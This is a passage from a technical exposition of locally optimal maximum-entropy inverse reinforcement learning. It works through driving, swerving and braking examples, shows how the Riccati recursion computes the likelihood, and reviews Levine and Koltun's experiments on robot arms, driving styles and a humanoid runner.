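The vector −H⁻¹g is the step from the demonstration to the peak of the fitted quadratic. In the two-second example, it leads from (2, 1) to (2.58, 0.97), which is the best the driver could have done. The term ½gᵀH⁻¹g is the reward at the demonstration minus the reward at the peak. These rewards are −41.00 and −38.71, so the term is −2.29.

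The first term alone would favour weights of zero, since a flat reward has no slope anywhere. The second term rules out zero weights because −H shrinks with the weights, and its log determinant falls towards minus infinity. A larger −H means a sharper peak, which concentrates probability on a small region and gives actions close to the peak a high density. Levine and Koltun summarise the formula as favouring rewards under which the demonstrations have small gradients and large negative Hessians.

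Because P is a density and not a probability, it can exceed one, and a positive log-likelihood is no sign of an error.

### Expanding around the best trajectory instead

One could also expand the reward around the trajectory that is most probable under the current weights. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a chapter of a draft textbook on adaptive control and reinforcement learning, takes this approach. If a* is the most probable list of actions, the gradient there is zero and the formula becomes

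ln P(a) ≈ R(a) − R(a*) + ½ ln|−H(a*)| − (d/2) ln 2π

The difference R(a) − R(a*) is the true reward gap between the demonstration and the best trajectory. Levine and Koltun only estimate this gap from the reward's slope and curvature at the demonstration. Demonstrations from the same starting state also share one Z, as in the exact model. In Levine and Koltun's version, each demonstration has its own Z, so the resulting densities need not integrate to one over everything the driver could do.

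The drawback of the textbook's version is that finding a* requires solving the planning problem. Because a* changes whenever θ does, the planner has to run again at every update. The recorded actions stay fixed, so if the reward is linear in the weights, one can compute each feature's derivatives at those actions once, before fitting starts, and update only the weighted sums after that.

With linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, the choice of expansion point does not affect the result. Both versions are exact because a quadratic equals its second-order expansion around any point.

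### Fitting weights to three accelerations

Suppose the driver is travelling at 23 metres per second, so that an acceleration of 2 would reach the limit in one second. If the features carry the minus signs, both weights are positive:

R(a) = −θ₁(a − 2)² − θ₂a²

On three occasions the driver accelerates at 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. The derivatives at any acceleration a are

g = 4θ₁ − 2(θ₁ + θ₂)a

H = −2(θ₁ + θ₂)

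The reward peaks at 2θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂), and the model is a normal distribution with that mean and a variance of 1/(2(θ₁ + θ₂)). The likelihood of a normal distribution is highest when its mean and variance equal those of the data, which are 1.5 and 0.06. The variance gives θ₁ + θ₂ ≈ 8.33, and the mean then gives θ₁ = 6.25 and θ₂ ≈ 2.08.

| Acceleration | Gradient g | ½gᵀH⁻¹g | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
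| 1.2 | 5 | −0.75 | −0.26 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 1.8 | −5 | −0.75 | −0.26 |

The average features in the data match those under the model, as they should in a maximum-entropy fit. The average of (a − 2)² is 0.31 in the data and 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31 under the model. The average of a² is 2.31 in both.

The average acceleration determines the ratio of the weights, three to one, and the scatter around that average determines their size. Doubling both weights leaves the peak at 1.5 but halves the predicted variance, and the average log-likelihood falls from −0.01 to −0.17. Halving the original weights lowers it to −0.11.

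In general, the best-fitting weights make the demonstrations fall short of their estimated peaks by d/2 units of reward on average. This is because multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the first term of the formula by c and adds (d/2) ln c to the second, and the sum is highest at that shortfall. In the table, the losses are 0.75, 0 and 0.75, which average 0.5. The size of the weights therefore depends on how far the driver strays from the peak.

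With only the middle recording, any weights in the ratio three to one put the peak exactly at 1.5, where the gradient is zero, and the log density is ½ ln(2(θ₁ + θ₂)) − 0.92. This has no maximum. Each tenfold increase in the weights adds 1.15, so an optimiser will keep increasing them until it hits a numerical limit. The same happens with a thousand recordings of exactly 1.5. A single long demonstration can avoid the problem if its actions scatter in a way that no choice of weights explains perfectly. Otherwise the scale has to come from outside the data. For example, a penalty of 0.1 per unit of weight would stop the growth at θ₁ + θ₂ = 5, but the penalty sets that total, which would be the same for any driver.

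Three recordings are enough to give finite weights, but the estimates are unreliable. The fit uses the average squared distance from the sample mean, which tends to understate the true variance in small samples. The usual correction divides the sum of squared distances by two instead of three, which gives 0.09 and would lower both weights by a third. Accelerometer noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would also raise the variance, from 0.06 to about 0.10, and lower the weights by 40%, even though the driver had not changed. In both cases, the ratio of the weights changes less than their size.

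### Linear rewards, matched features and concavity

Most rewards are not quadratic, but much of the exact theory still applies if they are linear in the weights. The second-order expansion of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expansions, so replacing R with its expansion around a demonstration is the same as replacing each feature with its own expansion there and keeping the same weights. The approximation is therefore equivalent to exact maximum-entropy IRL with slightly inaccurate features.

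Feature matching still holds in the same modified form. For each demonstration, the approximation uses a Gaussian with mean a − H⁻¹g and covariance (−H)⁻¹. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed features minus the average of the expanded features over these Gaussians, so the two are equal at the best weights. A learner that plans with the fitted reward may act far from any demonstration, where the expansions are poor, so its true features need not match the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's performance therefore does not apply.

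The objective is also concave wherever −H is positive definite, meaning that the reward curves downward in every direction at each demonstration. This follows because g and H are linear in the weights, the log determinant is concave in −H, and −½gᵀ(−H)⁻¹g is concave in g and H together. The weights that meet this condition form a convex set, since averaging two sets of weights averages their Hessians. Any local maximum in this region is therefore the global maximum there. At the region's edge, the determinant reaches zero and the objective falls to minus infinity, so the best weights never lie on the edge, but an optimiser can cross it by taking too large a step.

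None of this holds for rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, such as neural networks. It also doesn't imply that the best weights under the approximation are close to those under the exact model.

### Swerving around an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle blocks the middle of the lane and a driver can pass it on either side. Let a be the sideways movement in metres, positive to the right, and take the reward

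R(a) = −θ₁(a² − 1)² + θ₂a

The first feature is highest one metre to either side, and a positive θ₂ means a preference for the right. Every recorded driver passes at exactly a = 1. Because the recordings are identical, fitting θ₁ would send it to infinity, so we hold it at 5 and fit only θ₂.

With no preference (θ₂ = 0), the gradient at a = 1 is zero and the Hessian is −8θ₁ = −40, so the approximate Z is √(2π/40) = 0.396. The exact value is 0.834. Half of it comes from the other side of the obstacle, which an expansion around a = 1 does not include. The remaining discrepancy arises because each peak is not quite a parabola.

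Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, gives the first correction for the shape. For a single action, measured in units that make the curvature at the peak equal to one, the true area exceeds the Gaussian area by a fraction

(5/24) × (third derivative)² − (1/8) × (fourth derivative)

where the derivatives are those of minus the reward. Here that comes to 15/(64θ₁) − 3/(64θ₁) = 3/(16θ₁), or 3.75% at θ₁ = 5. The full error at each peak is 5.2%.

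An error of this kind harms the fit only if it changes with the weights. Missing half of Z lowers ln Z by ln 2 for every θ₁, so it has no effect on θ₁, but it does affect θ₂. In the exact model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ₂ is the observed average of a minus the expected average. With no preference, the two sides are equally likely, so the expected average is 0 and the slope is 1. The exact likelihood rises until θ₂ is about 2.4, where the model predicts that roughly 99% of drivers pass on the right.

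In the approximation the only bell curve sits at a = 1. The expected average is 1, the same as the observed one, and the slope is 0. Written out, the approximate log density is

−θ₂²/(16θ₁) + ½ ln(8θ₁) − ½ ln 2π

which is highest at θ₂ = 0 for any θ₁. More data will not help. If 80% of drivers pass on the right and 20% on the left, the exact fit is θ₂ ≈ 0.7, and the approximate fit is still zero, because the gradient at a = −1 is also θ₂. The method can learn about the side only from small shifts within each peak. If every driver passed at 1.05 metres, the fit would be θ₂ = 2.15. The sign would be right, but the evidence would be five centimetres of road position and not the choice of side.

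Levine and Koltun regard this blindness as partly an advantage. The approximation requires each demonstration to be only *locally optimal*, meaning better than every small variation of itself. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. An exact model would treat the route as evidence of what the driver wants. Similarly, if our drivers went right only because a police officer waved them that way, the correct value of θ₂ would be zero. But Levine and Koltun acknowledge that when demonstrations are the best available, their method doesn't use that fact, and methods that use it can learn more from each demonstration.

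The same difficulty arises in planning. *MPOGames* (2022) gives an example with two agents. One aims for either −1 or 1, with a small preference for 1, and the other tries to follow it. Under the exact maximum-entropy solution, the first agent's actions follow a mixture of two bell curves, and the follower hedges between the two destinations. The quadratic approximation instead gives two separate solutions, one for each destination.

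A natural fix is to add up a bell curve for each peak. With one on each side of the obstacle, Z is roughly proportional to exp(θ₂) + exp(−θ₂), and the slope at θ₂ = 0 is 1 again. *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (2022) searches for several peaks without needing a list of them in advance, and applies the Laplace approximation at each time step. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, deals with robots moving among pedestrians. It uses a mixture distribution that covers both the choice of going left or right and the natural variation in how people walk. But finding the peaks is itself a planning problem, and their number can grow quickly. Ten obstacles in a row, with two ways around each, allow 1,024 combinations.

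In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015) raise a second objection to expanding around demonstrations. A robot in a new situation has no demonstration to expand around, and starting from the wrong reference trajectory may produce a motion that people find unacceptable. They argue that robot arms usually go wrong in coarse choices, such as which side to approach an object from, and that existing planners already handle smoothness well.

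Their method therefore scatters possible arm positions around the straight line from start to goal, connects neighbouring positions into a graph, and matches each demonstration to a path through it. On the graph, Z is a sum, so exact maximum-entropy IRL is feasible. A separate optimiser then smooths the chosen path. They tested this on two seven-joint robot arms, with about 50 demonstrations per task from four people. One task was to approach an object from a specified side.

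### Curvature of the wrong sign

The Hessian of the swerving reward is −4θ₁(3a² − 1). It is negative near each peak and positive in the valley between them, where |a| is below 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. If a driver moves over by only half a metre, the fitted parabola opens upwards and its exponential has infinite area, so the formula is undefined. The next table compares the exact and approximate log densities for θ₁ = 5 and θ₂ = 0.

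| Movement a | Hessian | Estimated peak | Exact log density | Approximate log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −66.4 | 1.04 | −0.79 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | −40.0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | −18.4 | 1.11 | −0.47 | −0.36 |
| 0.6 | −1.6 | 5.40 | −1.87 | −19.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | none | −2.63 | undefined |

The approximation is already very poor at 0.6, although it still returns a number there. The curvature is so slight that the estimated peak lies 5.4 metres to the right, and the estimated loss of reward is 18.4 when the true loss is 2.05. A single such demonstration can outweigh dozens of good ones and pull the weights towards values that increase its curvature.

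With several actions the failure can go undetected. Levine and Koltun note that the log determinant is undefined when the determinant of −H isn't positive, but if the reward curves upward in two directions, the two wrong signs multiply to a positive determinant, and the formula returns an ordinary-looking value for an infinite integral. The formula's first term can also be positive, which favours weights that give the demonstration a steep slope. Checking that −H is positive definite catches the failure, and a standard matrix factorisation does this with little extra computation. Levine and Koltun start their optimiser from weights that pass this test, using a temporary extra term in the reward.

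A demonstration in a valley may mean that the weights are wrong, since a driver who reliably stops at half a metre probably isn't aiming for one metre. The driver may also have hesitated. The exact model gives such a driver a low but finite density, whereas the approximation has to exclude any weights that put the driver in a valley.

### Higher-order terms over many actions

With one action and one peak, the shape error is modest for a fairly consistent driver. It shrinks as the weights grow, because a sharper bell curve covers a smaller region, which a parabola fits better. The approximation is therefore better for people who stay close to the peak than for erratic ones. At θ₁ = 0.5, the first correction to the swerving example is 37.5%.

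Longer trips add dimensions to the integral, which can make the Gaussian approximation less accurate. Katsevich analysed integrals of exp(−n z(x)) in d dimensions, where n is a common multiplier that corresponds to the rationality coefficient β in IRL. If the higher derivatives of z do not grow too large, the relative error of the Gaussian formula is at most of order d²/n, and a quartic example shows that it can be that large. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) expands ln Z instead of Z and adds corrections built from higher derivatives. With one correction, the remaining error is of order d³/n², and with enough corrections the expansion works for any n much larger than d. Below that threshold, the probability no longer concentrates near the peak, so derivatives at one point cannot describe it.

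For a hundred accelerations and a multiplier of 10,000, d²/n is 1, which gives no guarantee, while d³/n² is 0.01. These are orders of magnitude that omit constants, and they describe bad cases. If the reward were a sum of separate terms, one for each acceleration, the integral would be a product of a hundred one-dimensional integrals and the error would be of order d/n, also 0.01. A real trip falls between the bad cases and this separable one, because every acceleration changes all the later speeds.

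Both analyses assume a single global peak and expand the integrand there. They don't cover the extra error from expanding at a demonstration some distance from the peak, as in the table's row for 0.6, or from missing a peak on the other side of an obstacle.

### Braking at the limit

Suppose a pedestrian steps out and a driver wants to brake at 10 m/s², but the tyres allow only 8. The driver brakes as hard as possible, so the acceleration is a = −8, and the reward is −θ(a + 10)². The gradient at −8 is −4θ, so harder braking would raise the reward. The gradient is nonzero at the driver's best available action because the tyres prevent harder braking.

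The closed form integrates over all accelerations, including impossible ones, so it treats this slope as a mistake by the driver. The resulting log-likelihood is −4θ + ½ ln(2θ) − 0.92, which is highest at θ = 0.125. An observer would conclude that the driver typically misses the intended braking by 2 m/s² and cares little about the error. If the integral covers only accelerations above −8 m/s², the density at the limit grows roughly as 4θ, so the likelihood of the same recording keeps rising as θ increases.

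A second feature can hide the problem. Suppose the observer's model includes a discomfort penalty, −θ₂a², but the driver ignores comfort in an emergency. Setting θ₂ to a quarter of θ moves the peak to exactly −8 and makes the gradient there zero. The fit then looks perfect, but the observer wrongly infers that a driver who was braking as hard as possible prefers to brake gently.

When the limit is known, one remedy is to treat the actions at the limit as fixed and apply the formula to the others. This avoids the bias but ignores the information in the fixed actions. Another is to represent braking with an unbounded variable and convert it to an acceleration that levels off at −8. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* favours such changes of variable for hard constraints in general, because methods that impose the constraint directly can find the most probable trajectory but not the distribution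 around it.

Soft limits cause a related problem. The same chapter shows sample trajectories for a self-driving vehicle on a road where crossing the boundaries carries a high penalty. The most probable trajectory stays clear of the boundaries, so they don't affect the Gaussian approximation around it, and the samples drift further sideways over time. Solving the planning problem again after every sampled step takes the boundaries into account, and the samples then settle into two lanes.

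The same problem can affect fitted weights. If a penalty has zero slope and zero curvature at every demonstration, its weight drops out of the closed form and keeps its initial value. The exact model would raise the weight, because never touching a boundary is evidence that drivers dislike it. Yes-or-no features, such as whether the car has left the road, are the clearest case because they are flat almost everywhere. Levine and Koltun's method requires features with usable derivatives, while Byravan and colleagues' graph method works with about a hundred yes-or-no features.

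An observer who doesn't know the limits needs to compare the behaviour with behaviour recorded without them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) first fits a distance-based reward to people walking across an empty floor. It then uses the paths of 16 volunteers around an obstacle to infer which one-foot squares were off limits. The method found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not mark every blocked square, but the ones it marked were enough to make the rest unlikely to be visited.

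## Simulated robot arms and the 2012 algorithm for long action sequences

The closed form requires the gradient and the Hessian of the total reward with respect to the actions. Most rewards also depend on states, and each action affects every later state. In a robot arm, for example, the torque (turning force) that a motor applies in the first tenth of a second affects where the hand ends up. In 2012, Levine and Koltun published an algorithm that accounts for all these effects in computing time proportional to the length of the movement. They tested it on simulated arms with up to eight links and on human driving in a simulator.

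### Tracing each action through later states

Write sₜ for the state that follows action aₜ. Two matrices describe how the dynamics respond to small changes around the demonstration. Aₜ is the change in sₜ per unit change in the previous state, and Bₜ is the change in sₜ per unit change in aₜ. A small change in the third action therefore alters the third state by a factor of B₃, the fourth by A₄B₃ and the fifth by A₅A₄B₃. Levine and Koltun collect the transposes of these products in a matrix J, with a row for each action and a column for each state. (The paper's formula for J has the wrong indices, as Levine and Koltun acknowledge on their project page.) The chain rule then gives

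g = gₐ + J gₛ

H = Hₐ + J Hₛ Jᵀ + C

Here gₐ and Hₐ are the direct derivatives of the reward with respect to the actions, gₛ and Hₛ are its derivatives with respect to the states, and C is a correction for curved dynamics.

For the driver who starts at 20 metres per second and accelerates at 2 and then at 1, the speeds are 22 and 23. With weights of −2 and −3, the speed penalty has slopes of 12 and 8 at those speeds, and the discomfort penalty has slopes of −12 and −6 at those accelerations. The first acceleration raises both speeds, so its total slope is −12 + 12 + 8 = 8. The second raises only the last speed, so its slope is −6 + 8 = 2. The curvatures add in the same way, giving −6 − 4 − 4 = −14 for the first acceleration, −6 − 4 = −10 for the second, and −4 off the diagonal for the one speed that both accelerations affect.

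C is zero for this driver because the speed is a linear function of the accelerations. Suppose instead that the driver chooses a pedal position p, that pressing harder has a diminishing effect, and that the discomfort penalty applies to p:

next v = v + p − 0.1p²

At p = 2, the speed rises to 21.6, where the speed penalty has a slope of 13.6. The second derivative of the speed with respect to the pedal is −0.2, so C = −0.2 × 13.6 = −2.72, about 27% of the total curvature of −10.16. The term is also nonzero at the best pedal position, because the driver is still below the limit there and the speed penalty still has a slope.

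### From cubic to linear cost

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, shows how to stack the actions of every time step into one vector. With T steps and d controls, the vector has Td entries. The computation needed to solve for H⁻¹g directly grows with the cube of Td, so doubling the length of a demonstration multiplies the computation by eight.

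Most of H has a simple structure that a faster method can exploit. The reward at each step depends only on that step's state and action, so Hₐ and Hₛ have nonzero blocks only along the diagonal. J is triangular because an action cannot change an earlier state, and a short recursion generates all its blocks. Only C lacks such a structure, since the last state can depend on every pair of actions. Levine and Koltun therefore drop C, which amounts to linearising the dynamics around the demonstration, but keep the curvature of the reward.

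One can compute the gradient without C in a single pass from the last step to the first. For the driver, the pass starts with the slope of 8 at the final speed and adds 12 at the earlier one, so it carries back 8 and then 20. Adding the direct slopes of −6 and −12 gives 2 and 8, as before. Two similar passes, one backward and one forward, compute H⁻¹g and the determinant of −H. Computing the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight requires only the diagonal blocks of two large matrices, and the same passes provide those blocks.

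For a 13-second drive with ten decisions a second, a pedal and a steering wheel, the direct method works with 260 numbers and takes roughly 260³, or about 18 million, operations. The recursion works with small matrices at each of 130 steps. If the state has six numbers, adding the two controls makes eight, so the recursion takes roughly 130 × 8³, or about 67,000, operations. Levine and Koltun note that modern solvers still make the direct method practical for demonstrations of moderate length, and the direct method can keep C. Both methods gave similar results on their tasks, so dropping C did little harm there. It might do more harm in a system whose dynamics curve as sharply as the pedal's.

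### The linear-quadratic regulator

Control engineers have long used this kind of backward pass to solve the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) problem, which is to control a system with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. In the standard case, the goal is to keep both the state and the control effort small. Lall, in *Linear quadratic regulator*, notes that these aims usually compete, because a large effort can bring the state to zero quickly. His slides cover a least-squares solution, which handles all the actions together, and a dynamic-programming solution, which handles one step at a time.

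Dynamic programming starts at the last step, where one action remains. The remaining reward is quadratic in that action and the state before it, so the best action is a linear function of the state. Substituting the best action leaves a quadratic in the state alone, which is the value of that state. Adding this value to the reward at the previous step gives another quadratic, so the same calculation applies there.

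To write this down, let w and W be the slope and curvature of everything that depends on the state an action leads to: that state's own reward plus the value of continuing from it. Let rₐ and rₐₐ be the slope and curvature of the direct reward for the action. The derivatives of the action's value Q are

Qₐ = rₐ + Bᵀw and Qₐₐ = rₐₐ + BᵀWB

Qₛ = Aᵀw, Qₛₛ = AᵀWA and Qₐₛ = BᵀWA

where s now stands for the state before the action. Choosing the best action leaves a value with

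slope = Qₛ − QₐₛᵀQₐₐ⁻¹Qₐ

curvature = Qₛₛ − QₐₛᵀQₐₐ⁻¹Qₐₛ

The last line is the *Riccati recursion*. At the driver's second step, it gives a curvature of −4 + 16/10 = −2.4, which is added to the −4 from the speed penalty at the first step.

The maximum-entropy model replaces the best action with a distribution over actions, but the recursion stays the same. In a quadratic problem, the value under that distribution differs from the best value by a constant that does not depend on the state. Park and Levine use this fact to write the likelihood as a sum over time steps. With the constant that they leave out, each step contributes

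½QₐᵀQₐₐ⁻¹Qₐ + ½ ln|−Qₐₐ| − (d/2) ln 2π

| Step | w | W | Qₐ | Qₐₐ | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 | −10.0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 19.2 | −6.4 | 7.2 | −12.4 | −1.75 |

The total is −1.72, which matches the closed form for the whole trip. The product of the two curvatures, 10 × 12.4 = 124, is the determinant of −H. The recursion also detects wrong signs that cancel in the determinant, because −H is positive definite exactly when −Qₐₐ is positive definite at every step. *Square Root Gauss-Newton iLQR* (2026) requires the same condition in planning, so that each step of the backward pass has a closed form.

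The pass also produces a plan. In the example, the driver should accelerate at 2.58 in the first second. The acceleration in the next second should be 1.2, minus 0.4 for every metre per second by which the speed exceeds the recorded 22, which gives 0.97. When the dynamics are nonlinear, a planner can follow the new plan, expand the reward around the resulting trajectory and repeat the pass until the plan stops changing. This is called *iterative LQR*. Levine and Koltun's algorithm needs only one pass for each set of weights, because it always expands the reward around the demonstration, which doesn't change.

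Earlier researchers, including Ziebart in his 2010 thesis, had already fitted LQR models to behaviour by learning the entries of the quadratic reward matrix directly. Levine and Koltun argue that a matrix learned around one path gives little information about the reward elsewhere, unless the task is linear-quadratic. Their method learns the weights of features that are defined everywhere and uses the quadratic approximation only to calculate the likelihood.

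### The dummy feature

The optimiser has to start from weights under which the reward curves downward in every direction at every demonstration, and such weights can be hard to guess. Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature with zero gradient and a Hessian of minus the identity matrix, so its weight θᵣ is added to every diagonal entry of −H. They double θᵣ until −H is positive definite for all the demonstrations. In the swerving example with θ₁ = 5, −H is −5 for a driver who moves over by half a metre. If θᵣ starts at 1, it doubles until it reaches 8, which raises −H to 3.

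The dummy feature is not part of the person's reward, so its weight has to return to zero. Reducing it too quickly can make H nearly singular and the calculation unstable. A quadratic penalty on θᵣ would reach zero only if the penalty became infinitely strong, which causes numerical trouble too. Levine and Koltun use the *augmented Lagrangian* method, which adds

−½μθᵣ² + λθᵣ

to the log-likelihood and maximises the total repeatedly. After each round, λ falls by μθᵣ. If θᵣ has not decreased, μ also rises tenfold.

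Suppose the log-likelihood rises by 3 for each unit of θᵣ, with μ = 10 and λ = 0. The first round ends at θᵣ = 0.3, where the gain balances the penalty. λ then becomes −3, which cancels the gain, so the next round ends at θᵣ = 0 without a larger penalty. If the log-likelihood is curved, the process takes more rounds.

This procedure helps the optimiser move to better weights, but it cannot make a bad demonstration fit a good reward. If the only recording is the half-metre swerve and θ₁ is the only weight, −H equals −θ₁ once the dummy feature is removed, so θ₁ has to be negative. The best fit is −0.44, which turns the penalty on hitting the obstacle into an attraction. The exact Z is infinite for that weight because the reward grows without limit far from the obstacle. Adding a second recording at one metre requires a positive θ₁, so no weight satisfies both requirements and θᵣ can never reach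 zero.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum works only if someone has supplied suitable features. Levine and Koltun's second variant represents the reward as a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that passes through a set of chosen points and varies smoothly between them. The points are combinations of feature values that occur in the demonstrations. The algorithm learns the reward at each point and the smoothness settings, which control how quickly the reward changes with each feature. A prior favours using few features and prevents the points from becoming redundant. The approximation to Z stays the same because the curve, like any smooth reward, has a gradient and a Hessian. If the smoothness settings were fixed, the reward would be linear in the learned values and the concavity of the linear case would still hold, but learning the settings removes that guarantee.

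### Navigation and robot arms

Levine and Koltun first tested the algorithm on tasks where they knew the true reward. In a navigation task, a point moved in continuous steps across a plane. In the arm task, the controller set a torque at each joint of an arm that moved in a plane, and the reward depended on the position of the hand. Both rewards had a smooth peak in the centre surrounded by four pits, with a penalty on the squared size of each action. The linear variant used 25 Gaussian features, each centred on a point of an even grid, plus the squared size of the action.

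They compared their two variants with maximum-entropy IRL on a grid of states and actions, and with OptV, a method by Dvijotham and Todorov that learns the value of each state instead of the reward. For each learned reward, they computed the best paths from 32 random starting states outside the training set. They then measured the *reward loss*, which is how much less true reward these paths earned than the best paths under the true reward from the same states. They searched for globally best paths in both cases, so an algorithm could not score well just by reproducing the demonstrations.

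Levine and Koltun tested the navigation task with 4 to 64 demonstrations and repeated each test eight times. Half of the comparison used globally optimal demonstrations. The other half used locally optimal paths, which an optimiser had improved from a random start until no small change helped. Such a path is often worse than some quite different one. Both variants converged to the correct policy, and the linear one needed fewer demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL did not converge to the correct policy from the locally optimal paths, however many it received. The exact model includes the assumption that a person who passes up a much better path probably doesn't value it, so it treated the optimiser's failure to find better paths as a preference against them.

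The grid also introduced errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of local optimality. The reward loss does not measure whether the learned weights have the right overall scale, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the best paths unchanged. These results therefore show that the algorithm recovered the relative values of different places, but leave open whether it recovered how reliably the demonstrator pursued them.

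On a two-link arm, Levine and Koltun replaced the grid of features with just the hand's coordinates. A weighted sum of two coordinates cannot form a peak surrounded by pits, and only the Gaussian-process variant learned the reward. With the original features, the grid version of maximum-entropy IRL did worse than it had in the navigation task because the arm's dynamics are more complicated.

The researchers then added links. Each link adds an angle and a velocity to the state, so the arms ranged from four to sixteen state dimensions. The processing time of both variants grew moderately, and the quality of the learned rewards hardly declined. OptV's time grew exponentially because it divided the actions into a grid. Maximum-entropy IRL was intractable beyond two links. At ten grid points per dimension, a two-link arm has 10⁴ states, a three-link arm has 10⁶ and an eight-link arm has 10¹⁶.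 This is strong evidence that the local method is fast, but the same 25 features sufficed at every size, so a task whose reward becomes more complicated as joints are added would be a harder test.

### Three styles of human driving

The driving test used recordings of people controlling a simulated car's accelerator, brakes and steering. The Gaussian-process variant learned from sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver who cut off other cars, an evasive driver who drove fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater. Its features were speed, distance from the lane centres, and smooth bumps around the front, back and sides of other cars. Because there was no true reward to compare against, Levine and Koltun compared the learned driving with human recordings not used in training, measuring average speed and the time spent within two car lengths of other cars.

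| Style | Driving | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind (s) | Time close in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun conclude that the learned statistics closely resemble the human ones. The match is close for the aggressive driver's speed but weaker for several other entries. The learned tailgater drove 15% too slowly and never got in front of another car. The learned evasive driver spent 60% more time close behind other cars than the human did, although the style is defined by avoiding this. The three learned styles still rank in the same order as the human ones on speed and on time close behind. On time close in front,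 the aggressive driver ranks first in both cases, but the order of the evasive driver and the tailgater is reversed. The paper gives no margins of error, so chance differences between drives may account for some of the gaps. Similar averages also don't show that the learned car would brake or change lanes at the same moments as the person.

### A running humanoid

Park and Levine applied the linear method to a much larger system, a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. Motion capture records joint angles but not torques, so they first used a planner to find torques that reproduced the recorded run. They then learned weights for features such as the torque at each joint, the forward speed of the pelvis and the pull of each foot towards a target in each quarter of the stride. Starting from a standing posture, iterative LQR with the learned reward produced a run with a speed and stride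 length similar to the recorded one. With a simple hand-written reward for balance, forward speed and low torque, the humanoid tumbled.

They also pushed the runner sideways with a force of 5,000 newtons for a tenth of a second. Under the learned reward, the runner took a large sideways step and recovered. A controller that only tracked the original recording used very large torques to slide sideways while holding the recorded poses. On rough terrain, both controllers did reasonably well. Park and Levine call the results preliminary, and their features already described much of the behavior to be learned. The target speed was the recording's average speed, and the arm-swing feature, which received the largest weight, measured deviation from the recorded arm movement at each moment. The experiment shows that the likelihood remains practical for a whole body, but it is weaker evidence that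 the learned weights describe what a runner wants.

### What local optimality gains and loses

The swerving example showed that the local method learns nothing from a choice between separate peaks. Robot arms involve such choices too, since a two-link arm can reach most points with the elbow bent to either side. Suppose a person guides the arm to a cup twenty times and always keeps the elbow up. If they did so only because the arm started that way, fitting the exact model would produce a preference they don't have. The local method would avoid that error, but it would also miss the reason for the choice if a glass stood where the lowered elbow would have gone.

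Levine and Koltun argue that in complicated tasks, locally optimal examples can be easier for people to provide than globally optimal ones. Their approach suits skilled movements better than choices between plans.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) uses a broader notion of local optimality to study animals that complete a task as a series of subgoals, some of which may conflict. It divides the recording into stretches and requires the behaviour in each stretch to be optimal only over the states visited there. The goal can therefore differ between stretches, whereas Levine and Koltun allow only for better alternatives far from the recorded path.

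Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, criticise methods that look for a zero gradient along the recorded trajectory, because the resulting reward may make the observed behaviour only locally optimal. A controller that optimises such a reward may find a trajectory with higher reward and behave quite differently from the demonstrator. The objection also applies to Levine and Koltun's method, since its likelihood does not constrain the reward far from the data. The problem did not appear in their navigation test, which scored globally best paths. However, the demonstrations in that test started from random points across a small plane, and real recordings of a high-dimensional task could not cover the space so well.

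### Stated limits and later extensions

Levine and Koltun state that their method requires differentiable features, deterministic dynamics and a task of fixed length. Numerical differences can replace derivatives that are hard to derive by hand, but they do not remove discontinuities. Discontinuities in the dynamics cause the same problem. The forces on a foot change abruptly when it hits the ground, so Park and Levine used a softened model of contact. The need for differentiability remains for any method that expands the reward around a trajectory.

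Levine and Koltun also wanted to reduce the dependence on detailed, hand-made features. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) addressed this problem for robot torque control in *Guided Cost Learning*. They represented the reward with a neural network and estimated Z from sampled trajectories, without needing to know the dynamics. However, a neural network doesn't provide a short list of weights to interpret. This hardly matters for a robot that only has to perform the task, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how much a person minds effort.

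The LQR form needs little change to handle random disturbances added to each state. If the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic, the disturbances lower the expected reward by an amount that no action can change. The curvatures and the feedback rule stay the same. The observer only has to account for the difference between the next state that the dynamics predict and the one that occurred. *Brunovsky Riccati Recursion for Linear Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives the recursion with an offset at each step, which can represent that difference.

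People also misjudge where they are, and a researcher may see their movements but not the muscle commands behind them. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) models a person who gets noisy observations of the state, forms a best estimate and acts on it. The researcher sees only the states, so the method keeps a Gaussian distribution over what the person might believe and updates it at every step. Like Levine and Koltun's method, it linearises around the recorded trajectory. It then needs one backward pass to compute the person's policy and one forward pass to compute the likelihood.

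They tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 100 sets of true parameters per task and 50 trajectories per set. They compared it with a linearised maximum-causal-entropy model that does not account for noisy perception. That model requires the actions as input, so they gave it estimates reconstructed from the movements. The table shows the median error as a fraction of the true value.

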